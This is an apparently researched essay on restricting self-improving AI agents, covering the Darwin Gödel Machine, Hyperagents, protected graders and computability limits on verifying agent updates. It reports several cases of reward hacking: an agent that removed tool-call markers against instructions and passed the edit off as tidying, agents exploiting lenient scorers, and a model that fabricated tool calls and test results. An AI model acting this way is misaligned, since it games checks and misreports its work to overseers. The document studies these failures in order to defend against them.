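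Index registers were enough for stepping through an array because the programmer knew in advance that only a single address had to vary. The program could keep that address as data and leave its instructions alone. No such feature could replace a loader or a JIT compiler, because their job is to run code that didn't exist when they were written. System designers therefore let these components continue to create code and stopped nearly all other programs from doing so. Far fewer programs could then change their own machine code, but those that still could, such as the JIT compiler in a browser, were among the hardest to verify.

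## AI agents that rewrite their own code and prompts

Like a JIT compiler, a self-improving agent has to create and run new code. Its designers can't forbid that, so they limit which files the agent may rewrite. In the files it may rewrite, the agent can usually still write any Python program.

### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The name alludes to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. They considered such proofs impossible in practice and relied on benchmark tests instead.

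The system keeps an archive of agents. At first the archive holds one simple agent, which gives a language model a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The model's weights stay frozen. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A model reads the parent's code and its logs from a benchmark task, then proposes one general improvement. The agent can't edit the prompt that controls this step.
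3. The parent, using the frozen model, writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the best children face another 140. The system discards children that don't compile or can no longer edit code, and archives all the others, however low their scores.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were all in the harness. For example, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, but later ones could replace a single passage. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

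These scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The system performed worse when the experimenters removed the archive and always built on the latest working version. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a checker that rejected every drop in score would have ended the lineage that produced that agent.

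### The run that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log, its output listed six tests as passed when none had run.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really called a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents earned up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if they also used tools throughout. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

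One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the score. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the scoring code could no longer detect it. The edit looked like routine tidying, with a comment describing it as a switch from text markers to a structured format.

The agent couldn't change the scoring code, but its own code produced the records that the scoring code read. The code that produces those records therefore belongs in the trusted base as well. A very simple checker that rejected any edit to the lines that wrote the markers would have been enough here, but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

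### Making the improving procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark and its self-editing both requiring coding skill, so an agent that gets better at one should get better at the other. An agent that reviews scientific papers would not get better at editing itself by getting better at reviewing.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent was told only to modify any part of the codebase. Later meta agents had added code to compare scores across generations, a memory file for conclusions and plans, and rules that favored bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end.

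To test whether the procedure itself had improved, the experimenters froze meta agents from runs on paper review and robot training. They then had each one develop an agent to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task that was new to the meta agents. After 50 rounds, these agents had a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for agents developed by the original meta agent.

An AI system's next step is harder to predict when the system can rewrite the procedure it uses to change itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single prompt shapes every proposed change, and a reviewer can read it. A hyperagent's procedure is a product of its own earlier changes, so the reviewer has to read it again in each version.

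Hyperagents can change their prompts, tools, memory, control flow and error handling, but they cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

### Protecting the grader

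*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) explicitly separates what an agent may rewrite from what it can't change. The agent, called the Infinity Machine, works on research problems whose answers a program can check. It can't change its kernel, which contains the scoring code, the hidden test data, the archive and the spending limits. Everything it may rewrite is in what Ganesan calls the genome, which includes prompts, tools, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the improvement procedure.

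When the agent proposes a change to itself, the kernel first checks that the change affects only genome files, alters at most 12 of them, and leaves every kernel file byte-for-byte identical. This check is certain and takes little compute because it compares files without analyzing what a program does. Von Neumann's rule about addresses was similar, but a reader could still analyze programs that followed it, whereas the genome can contain arbitrary Python and English. The kernel's check can establish that the grader is unchanged, but not how the new agent will behave.

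The kernel also records tool calls itself, which closes the loophole in the marker experiment. A change that passes the file check must then pass performance tests and cost no more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for human review, since a gain that large may indicate cheating.

These defenses have barely been tested so far. Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the performance tests, and the kernel rejected it because of its cost. The original genome produced all the research results, and Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

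But protecting the scoring code doesn't make it correct. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round, without modifying the kernel. One task was to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers using as few parameters as possible. An agent moved four parameters into the surrounding Python code as constants, which the scorer didn't count, and so reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes.

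Mathematical proof leaves much less room for this kind of cheating. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker for mathematical proofs. The agents can rewrite a workspace of prompts, tools and procedures through a constrained edit interface, but not the Lean checker or the code that runs it.

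Lean won't accept a wrong proof, but an agent might prove an easier theorem than the one it received. The fixed code therefore attaches the returned proof to the original statement and rejects any command that could introduce a different theorem. It also rejects `sorry` and `admit`, which let Lean accept an unfinished proof. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, so it can't patch the checker in memory.

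The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 held-out competition problems, and the best one solved 45.1%. People can trust those solutions without understanding the agent's procedure, because Lean checks each proof independently. Few other tasks have such an exact specification of success.

### When an approved change becomes unsafe

A modification can also pass every test and become unsafe later, when its surroundings change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that carry out requests only if the user has permission. In each generation, a language model wrote two new versions of a program, usually to make it use fewer resources. The researchers independently recorded every effect and checked that the program completed permitted requests, so a version that refused everything couldn't pass as safe.

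The typical problem looked roughly like this:

```
# First version: ask every time
if service.allows(token):
    act()

# Cheaper version: ask again only if the token has changed
if token.version != saved_version:
    saved_answer = service.allows(token)
    saved_version = token.version
if saved_answer:
    act()
```

The version that reuses `saved_answer` relies on the invariant that it matches what the service would answer now. This holds as long as every change in permission also changes the token's version. Suppose the service later lets users lend their permissions. If Ann lends Bob a permission and then loses it, Bob loses it too, but his token's version stays the same, so the program keeps acting for him without permission.

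The experimenters introduced changes of this kind after four generations. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work, and those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The unoptimized first version also stayed correct in every case because it still asked every time.

The experimenters then ran 48 longer histories, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe program through all 100 rounds in 22 histories, even though the archive in each already contained a correct one. When the experimenters instead retested the archive after the change and continued the search, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the updated tests. Three of those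 programs were still unsafe on independently written combinations of events, so passing the updated tests did not guarantee safety.

Retesting only the parent program, the one the model would edit next, left as many unsafe programs running as before. Retesting the program about to run stopped all unsafe programs from running on the main tests, even when some parents were unsafe.

Another problem arose when every new version failed. Many systems, including the evaluation-free agent from Ren and colleagues, then keep the current version, which leaves an unsafe program running if that version is itself unsafe. In the experiment, two models each tried to repair the same 42 faulty programs, and in 14 of the 84 attempts every proposal failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the first version made all 14 safe. Returning to the first version works only if that version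 is still correct. If no stored version passes the current tests, the system has to pause.

These precautions preserved most of the benefit. In the main experiment, systems that tested every version fully, or returned to an older version that passed current tests, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run. However, the programs were small and had exact permission rules, so they were much easier to test than a whole agent.

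### Prompts as unanalyzed instructions

Much of what these agents rewrite is English, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In one *Hyperagents* run, the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Generation 64 predicted acceptance for 53% of papers and was right 61% of the time. After some rewording, generation 66 predicted acceptance for 94%, and its accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance. The meta agent's notes attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work". That explanation may be wrong, but a person reviewing the new prompt would have been unlikely to object to those phrases.

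When a programmer changes `>` to `>=` in Python, the language's definition determines exactly which inputs are affected. English instructions to a model have no formal semantics, meaning no rules a checker could use to derive what "critical yet fair" will make the model do, so someone has to run the model to find out.

The change that the Infinity Machine rejected was four short notes of advice in the agent's playbook: don't repeat earlier searches, try some ideas for 60 seconds before committing the budget, distrust progress on a stand-in for the real score, and use the supplied checker. Agents with the notes ran more experiments and cost 2.02 times as much, for a gain of 0.017 in the score, even though most of the advice sounds like ways to save money. Ganesan made only one such comparison, so chance may account for part of the difference, but nobody could have predicted from the notes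 that the cost would double.

Memory raises the same difficulty and also carries an agent's conclusions forward. The hyperagents' memory file contained explanations of why particular generations had failed, and later generations consulted them before making changes, so a mistaken explanation could influence many later edits. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contaminated benchmarks can leave lasting changes in self-modifying agents.

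Restricting the programming language would therefore help answer only some questions about an agent's behavior. If an agent had to write its code in a language that a checker could fully analyze, but could still rewrite its prompts freely, the checker couldn't predict which actions the model would choose. It could still establish which actions were possible, because the model can act only through the tools the code provides.

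### What each fixed part costs

Several of these experiments compared a system in which some part was fixed with one in which that part could change:

| Part | What the score measures | Score with the part fixed | Score with the part free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving procedure | Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Improving procedure | Designing rewards for robot training | 0.213 | 0.372 |
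| Rule for choosing parents | Average of the two tasks above | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Set of test tasks | Held-out Lean problems | 32.0% | 45.1% |

The first row overstates how much a fixed improving procedure hurts performance. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix that. The olympiad grading test had the same flaw. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to the new tasks by hand, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. Neither result differed significantly from the hyperagents' scores. Hyperagents also did no better than the original system on coding, which the fixed procedure was designed for. The main drawback of a fixed procedure may be that people have to adapt it to each new kind of task.

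Fixing the rule for choosing parents had no visible cost. The hand-written rule gives each agent a weight of *s* / (1 + *n*), where *n* is its number of working children. The value of *s* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the agent's score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − *m*)))

Here *m* is the average of the three best scores. If *m* is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent. Hyperagents that started by choosing parents at random and could rewrite the selection rule reinvented several textbook methods. None beat this formula, though the differences were not statistically significant.

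*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a better rule, based on the observation that an agent's benchmark score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. The rule pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 tests out of 10 but its two children pass 2 and 1, for 9 out of 30. Another passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 7, for 17 out of 30. The rule favors the second agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the system reached 56.67%, against 50% and 53.33% for two older systems, and used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents had no more control over the rule than before.

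It is less certain how much fixed test tasks limit performance. In the better of the two Lean runs, the system replaced problems that every agent had solved, often with harder ones, though the rules for replacing them stayed fixed. But Li and colleagues report only one run of each kind. They also tested eight evolved agents from the run with changing problems on the held-out problems, and only two from the run with fixed problems, which gave the first run more chances of a high score.

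None of these studies measured how much a fixed evaluator limits an agent's improvement. Experimenters would have to let an agent edit its evaluator, then judge the results with a second evaluator that the agent couldn't edit, since an agent that controls its own grading can raise its score without getting better. Ganesan didn't test the Infinity Machine with any part of its kernel removed. All these systems also kept their language models frozen, so they don't show how much an agent could gain by retraining its model. The 43% saving in the permission experiments excludes what was spent on repeatedly testing the programs.

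## The argument that the old lesson applies to AI agents

The case for restricting self-improving agents in the way that programmers restricted themselves has four premises:

1. Giving up GOTO and self-modifying code made programs much easier to analyze and cost programmers little.
2. Agents that rewrite themselves are hard to analyze for a similar reason.
3. A comparable restriction exists for these agents.
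4. Its cost in performance would be tolerable.

Developers should therefore adopt the restriction.

This section reconstructs the argument, because apparently only parts of it have been published. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links self-modifying agents to the history of self-modifying code, and observes that self-improvement becomes harder to control as it becomes more open-ended. Yin and colleagues proposed that clear rules should limit the changes their Gödel Agent makes to itself, "without stifling creativity". This assumes that such rules exist and that their drawbacks would be acceptable.

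### Why removing a feature can help

njs's *Notes on structured concurrency* gives perhaps the best defense of trading expressiveness for analyzability. If any function may contain an unrestricted jump (GOTO), a reader can't assume that a call to `print` will return to the line after it. Avoiding GOTO in your own code doesn't help much if the libraries you call may use it, so the language has to remove it for everybody. Removing it also made new features possible, such as Python's `with` statement, which can close a file automatically at the end of a block. That would make little sense if a jump could land in the middle of the block.

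njs then applied the lesson to programs that do several things at once. Many languages let a function start a background task and return while the task is still running, perhaps using a file that the caller is about to close. Trio, a Python library that njs wrote, lets tasks start only inside a block that waits for all of them to finish. So the GOTO lesson has carried over to a new field at least once, although people still wrote and read the programs, and njs offers reasoning and examples rather than error counts.

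Error counts for GOTO are just as scarce. Self-modifying code is an even weaker precedent, because index registers were more convenient anyway. The two histories may show only that people lose little from a restriction once they have something better to use. If so, the argument depends on whether self-improving agents have a similar replacement for what the restriction removes.

### Different readers and different authors

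On this reconstruction, the reader in all three cases lacks a fixed text to reason about. An unrestricted jump makes it hard to tell which line runs next, and a self-modifying program makes it hard to tell what that line will contain when it runs. With a self-rewriting agent, the reader doesn't yet have the text of the next version.

The newsletter essay *The Capability-Tractability Tradeoff* gives a general reason why expressiveness makes analysis hard. The more things a system can represent, the less they have in common, and the more likely a claim about all of them is to have a counterexample. For example, if an agent can change only the numbers in a settings file, every possible successor could well still call its overseer, but if the agent can write any Python program, some possible successors will not.

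Researchers have also done little work on what stays true of a system as it rewrites itself. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) reports finding only a little-cited paper from 1995 and work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Bukatin missed proofs by Cai and colleagues and by Myreen about self-modifying machine code, but those cover programs that change themselves in a few ways known in advance, and a language model's edits are far more varied.

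The main objection to the comparison is that Dijkstra's case rested on the limits of human readers. Mechanically translating GOTOs into one big loop produces code that is very hard for a person to read, but a tool can easily list the seven values of `line` and trace how each leads to the next. Tools have limits too, but these depend more on what a program can compute than on how readable it is. A restriction that helps human readers may therefore do little for an automated checker.

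Programmers in 1968 also differed from AI agents in that they generally wanted colleagues to understand their code. A self-improving agent keeps changes because they score well, so it will keep a change that exploits a gap in the checker as readily as a real improvement, even without any intent to cheat. There is little sign so far of deliberate sabotage. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents it produced. In two of the four cases where Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring, they said so openly, once when asked about risks in the work and once in a notebook.

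A rule that catches the usual mistakes is often good enough when programmers are cooperative. But a search process that tries many changes and keeps the best scorers may find whatever the rule misses, so the checker has to be sound. This strengthens the case for restricting expressiveness, but it also makes an adequate restriction harder to design.

### A fixed program with an editable table

A program that never alters its own code can still run new instructions if they are stored as data. This interpreter objection is a serious difficulty for any ban on self-modification. The following ten lines could control a simple coding agent:

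```
def run(rules, state):
    step = "start"
    while step != "stop":
        test, action, yes, no = rules[step]
        if state[test]:
            ACTIONS[action](state)
            step = yes
        else:
            step = no
    return state
```

`ACTIONS` is a fixed set of functions. `write_patch` asks a language model for a patch and sets `tests_pass` to false. `run_tests` sets it to true if the patch passes the project's tests, and `submit` sends the patch to the project. `always` is always true. Everything else is in the rule table:

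| Step | Condition | Action if true | Then go to | Otherwise go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | `always` | `write_patch` | `check` | `stop` |
| `check` | `always` | `run_tests` | `decide` | `stop` |
| `decide` | `tests_pass` | `submit` | `stop` | `start` |

The agent writes patches until one passes, then submits it. If the agent may edit the table but not the ten lines of code, it can change `tests_pass` in the last row to `always`. It will then submit its first patch even if the tests fail. A checker that only looks for changes to the code will miss this change. The table also brings back GOTO, because its last two columns are jumps to any row. If one of the actions can edit the table, the agent can rewrite its instructions while it runs.

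The fixed actions determine how much a table can express. Suppose they can add 1 to or subtract 1 from any of a few counters, which can grow without limit. The interpreter treats a counter at zero as false, so the table can also test for zero. That is enough to express any computation, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s for machines of this kind.

The blog post *What makes a programming language powerful* describes computer scientist Matthias Felleisen's more exact version of the distinction between convenience and computability. In Felleisen's sense, removing a feature makes a language less expressive if programmers can't replace it without restructuring the rest of the program. But a Turing-complete language can always run an interpreter for a language that has the feature, so a ban on self-modifying code can make some programs awkward to write without ruling out their behavior.

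Real systems contain many such tables. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, point out that a Linux program file includes tables the system uses to adjust the code as it loads. These tables are Turing-complete by themselves, and so are those that common PC processors use to translate memory addresses. They can change code that a digital signature had supposedly fixed. Bratus and colleagues conclude that every input is a program for whatever software processes it. The 2026 call for papers for LangSec, a workshop on the security of input handling, started from the same principle.

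In a language-model agent, the prompt acts as the table and the model as the interpreter. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The proof shows only that such a transformer exists, and a trained model may not follow such prompts reliably. But it means that freezing an agent's code and weights, and letting it edit only its prompts, doesn't in principle limit what it can compute.

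### Where self-modification begins

Some people in online debates about whether an AI should be able to modify itself denied that there was a clear boundary to enforce. Learning a fact changes how a system will behave later, and so does making a promise. An AI that can't edit its own code might write a new program and run that instead. Two programs could also keep rewriting each other without either modifying itself.

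Others replied that being able to calculate anything is different from being able to run code anywhere. A web page can simulate a browser inside its own window, but it can't replace the real browser around it. This distinction between computability and reach lets designers limit where code can run without limiting what it can calculate. However, a convincing fake browser can still trick the user into installing something.

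One participant suggested treating self-modification as a matter of degree, measured by the ratio of the time an AI takes to emulate a program to the time the program would take to run directly on the same machine. An AI that can write and run machine code has a ratio of 1. One that can write only in a higher-level language might have a ratio of 10 to 100, and one that had to work everything out on paper tape would be billions of times slower. On this view, a ban mainly slows certain behavior.

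Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whichever part of a system carries out a modification must stay unmodified while it does so, and notes that existing designs fix some part by construction, such as the benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the fixed part may be as small as a ten-line interpreter, which by itself guarantees very little.

### Limiting the rule format

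A limited rule format can restore a useful boundary between an AI's fixed and editable parts. In the same debates, one person proposed an AI with fixed procedures for thinking and deciding, and an editable database of facts and reasoning methods. A filter would admit only valid methods, as a proof checker does with proofs. Critics answered that human-level learning requires an AI to write code for itself, and that someone would then have to check each new piece together with all the others.

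The small coding agent shows how such a filter could work. Suppose a checker accepts a table only if every row with the action `submit` has the condition `tests_pass`. No matter how the agent arranges the other rows, it can't submit a patch that failed the tests, because writing a patch sets `tests_pass` to false and only passing the tests sets it to true. The checker only has to read each row once.

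This checker is conservative: it would reject a table in which one row tests `tests_pass` and then leads to another row that always submits, even if no other row leads there. Guaranteeing that the agent eventually stops would require a stricter limit on the tables. The checker could allow jumps only to later rows, so that every run would end as long as each action finishes. But the agent could then not keep trying until a patch passed, unless the table contained a separate copy of the rows for each attempt.

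Rules about the table also cannot limit what the patch does when `run_tests` executes it. The patch is new code from the language model, and if nothing else confines it, it might rewrite the table or set `tests_pass` to true.

Bratus and colleagues recommend making input formats simple enough for a checker to work out the effects of any input. Where that isn't possible, they would treat the data as code and use cryptography to ensure it doesn't change. Agent designers have tried versions of both.

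*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a database of rules, which a fixed program executes without calling a language model. Between runs, a model studies the agent's failures and proposes edits. Each edit must specify which entry it changes and how, in a format that a checker can verify. In one example, the agent keeps trying to put an object into a closed cabinet. The model proposes a rule that tells the agent to open a container if it is closed but can be opened, and the agent is holding an object that the task requires it to put there. The checker rejects malformed edits, such as a rule that relies on an undefined condition. An edit that passes must then improve performance on the failed cases, or at least make the agent more efficient, without harming performance on protected cases.

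Such rules are easy to read one at a time, but a large set may have unexpected effects. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) warns that individually useful updates can interact and break behavior that used to work. Its harness therefore retests the accumulated rules as a set.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes freezing the data instead. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. After loading a skill, the agent can't edit it for the rest of the session without a person's approval, and an edited skill has to pass verification again before the next session. This is similar to write-xor-execute, but for text that a language model interprets.

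### What a restriction might cost

Böhm and Jacopini's theorem showed that programs without GOTO can compute every function that programs with it can. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) offers a partial counterpart for agents. It treats an agent's code as changeable data inside a fixed process, and rewriting that data doesn't enlarge the class of tasks that the process can compute with the same resources. But no theorem shows that a restricted agent will fix as many bugs on the same budget, so any loss of skill has to be measured.

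Even the theoretical reassurance no longer holds if a restriction removes basic operations. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows, in an example about repairing programs, that allowing a new operation can make solutions reachable that no program could reach through the old interface. Similarly, if nothing in `ACTIONS` can be used to search documentation, no rule table will make the agent search it.

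Some restricted agents have performed very well. Cao and colleagues' agent succeeded every time on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The best earlier agent they compared it with succeeded in about 95% of tasks. A language model succeeded in 97.8% when it could consult the same rules through tools, but in only 50% when the rules were in its prompt. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the restricted agent beat the best rival by 52% to 51%. In these simulations, the agent receives structured descriptions of objects and chooses from known actions, which makes a rule format much easier to design than it would be for general software work.

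In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict the model's control over the order of steps. Ordinary code handles loops and branches and calls the model for judgments and text. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored 86.8% in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The design also changed how much history the model saw, so control flow may not explain the whole gain. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may go better when the model controls the order of steps. They also let the model write new functions, which the system keeps if they pass tests, so they restrict what happens during a run more than changes to the system's code.

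Unrestricted rewriting may bring little benefit anyway. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes free rewrites of whole files as fragile and prone to syntax errors, which is one reason existing systems limit where an agent can edit. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), agents made sensible changes to their harnesses but gained little over simpler ways of using extra attempts at a task. Much of what they saved was information a competent agent could rediscover within one attempt.

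Other results suggest a larger loss. In *Self-Harness* (2026), harness edits raised the score of an agent using the model GLM-5 from 46.1% to 57.0%. Among other things, the edits made changes to the environment persist from one shell command to the next. A rule limiting the agent to prompt edits might have prevented this. *PACE* (2026) restricts prompt edits to templates but allows free-form Python for structural changes, subject to tests. With that freedom, a small model discovered a loop that generates an answer, scores it and repairs it.

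A designer who has seen this loop can add it to a restricted format, much as language designers added `break` after seeing how programmers used GOTO. But the language designers had years of programs to study, and nobody has comparable evidence of what future agents will find useful. The disadvantage of a restriction also depends on competitors. In the online debates, one objection to an AI that couldn't modify itself was that unrestricted systems would overtake it, making its safety irrelevant.

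### Restricting something other than expressiveness

Even if all four premises are true, developers should adopt the restriction only if it compares well with other precautions. Bukatin suggests making changes gradually, such as by running new components slowly at first, introducing them in only a few copies of the system, and keeping some old copies unchanged. Small differences between versions should be easier to reason about, but in ordinary software a small edit can have a large effect. For example, changing one word in the coding agent's table let it submit untested or failing work.

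*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) instead bases the rules for approving a change on how to undo it and how reliably the system can evaluate it. Its platform can automatically deploy changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills that pass evaluation, because the old text is easy to restore. Operators can also restore old weights, but a person must approve weight changes because a learned model evaluates the results and may fail without anyone noticing. Agents can therefore keep much more expressive formats, but restoring an old prompt won't bring back a file the agent has already sent to somebody.

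## What theorems say about expressiveness and verifiability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Many other limits on checking programs follow from this one. To see why it is true, suppose somebody has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always gives the right answer about program `p` on input `x`. Somebody else could then write this:

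```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Given the text of a program, `contrary` loops forever if `halts` predicts that the program would stop on its own text, and stops otherwise. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. So any version of `halts` is wrong on at least one input.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's behavior, meaning the output it gives for each input. For any such property, no checker can correctly determine whether each program in a Turing-complete language has it.

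The proof shows that such a checker could solve the halting problem. We can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property (otherwise, we use the opposite property), and let Q be some program that has it. To find out whether a program M stops on input w, we write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Q on the new program's own input. If M stops on w, the new program behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If M never stops, the new program loops forever on every input and lacks the property. Checking the new program for the property would therefore determine whether M stops on w, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and w.

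The same trick works for actions:

```
def agent(task):
    run(M, w)
    delete_user_files()
```

This agent leaves the user's files alone exactly if M never stops on w.

Rice's theorem applies to a program's behavior, not its text. A checker can easily determine whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or mentions `delete_user_files`. A rule about text can also guarantee something about behavior. If calling `delete_user_files` is the only way to delete a file in a language, a program that never mentions that function never deletes a file. A checker that rejects every program that mentions it is therefore sound, but also conservative, because it rejects programs that mention the function only in a line that never runs.

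### Whether safety survives an update

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to programs that change themselves. Each possible program has a number, called its index. An update rule is a function Φ that takes the index *x* of the current version and gives the index Φ(*x*) of the next one. Φ can be any computable function, so it can describe an agent that rewrites all of its code.

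An update Φ preserves a safety property if the old and new versions of a program both have the property or both lack it. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide whether Φ does this for every starting program, provided three conditions hold. Φ must treat programs with the same behavior alike, it must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these conditions, whether Φ preserves safety depends only on the starting program's behavior, and it does so for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

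Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an agent's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers starting programs that are unsafe. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update rule removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every program that is safe now.

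Other update rules do give the stronger conclusion. Suppose an agent does harmless work and stores the text of a program M that it never runs. Its update rule produces a successor that runs M and then deletes the user's files. The current agent is safe whatever M is, but the successor is safe if and only if M never stops.

The paper also objects that nobody can renew a safety certificate before a change, which is when someone must decide whether to allow it. This is too pessimistic about agents that write their successors as files, because a checker can inspect the new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a new version may act for a while before the checker finishes, but this can happen only if operators let it start early.

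### Six settings or free-form code

The same paper concedes that the theorem may not apply if an agent can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction reduces its ability to improve itself. The restriction alone may not be enough, because the set could include a harmful change. If every permitted change turns a safe version into another safe version, an agent that starts safe stays safe however many changes it makes, for the same reason that a loop invariant holds on every pass.

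Suppose a coding agent can't edit its code but can adjust six settings: how many patches it tries, how long each test run may take, how many files it reads, how many old notes it consults, how many reviews it requests, and how long it waits before retrying. If each setting has ten possible values, there are one million configurations, and every sequence of changes, however long, ends in one of them. At a minute each, a thousand machines could test them all in about 17 hours, and a checker could then look up each proposed change in a table of the results. The tests would cover only the tasks the operators tried, but a person could also read the code once and prove properties that hold under all settings, such as that the agent never submits an untested patch.

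Free-form code has no such bound. Three characters typed on an English keyboard allow 857,375 possible strings, and a thousand allow about 10^1978. For any maximum length, the number of programs is finite, so a table of the safe ones exists. But Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no algorithm can produce this table for every length. If one could, a checker could judge any program by looking it up.

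Limiting what a program can become also makes tests more informative. In an example from *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a program checks a fixed subset of a number's last three binary digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are 1, and no otherwise. There are eight such rules, and testing the inputs 1, 2 and 4 shows which one the program follows, and therefore its answer for every number. The inputs 3, 5 and 6 wouldn't be enough, because two of the rules give the same answers on all three. This method requires knowing beforehand that the program follows one of the eight rules. The paper proves that no general method can work out a sufficient set of tests from arbitrary code.

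### Small auditors for powerful agents

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having another AI system audit the agent only moves the problem to the auditor. To verify everything a Turing-complete agent might do, the auditor must itself be Turing-complete, so it would need to be audited too.

Pérez-Acle proves that even on finite machines, a checker that is always right about programs using up to *m* bits of memory must itself use more than roughly *m* bits. Otherwise, one of those programs could run the checker on its own text and do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

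But an auditor doesn't have to judge every program. Suppose the agent must supply a proof that its next version is safe. A proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. It doesn't have to find the proof or simulate the agent, so it can be a short program that always stops, even if the agent is far more complicated. For instance, Li and colleagues' self-modifying proof agents rewrote their tools and procedures while the Lean checker stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita later accepts that proof-carrying code keeps the verifier fast, but notes that the agent can't make safe changes whose proofs are too complex. The argument about endless auditors also depends on the assumption that every auditor modifies itself, which a fixed proof checker doesn't do.

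The paper also argues against simple auditors on the grounds that any checker that always finishes can examine a program's behavior on only finitely many inputs, so an agent could behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound objection to testing, but the program the paper constructs to fool the auditor contains a branch for the untested inputs, and a checker that reads code could find it.

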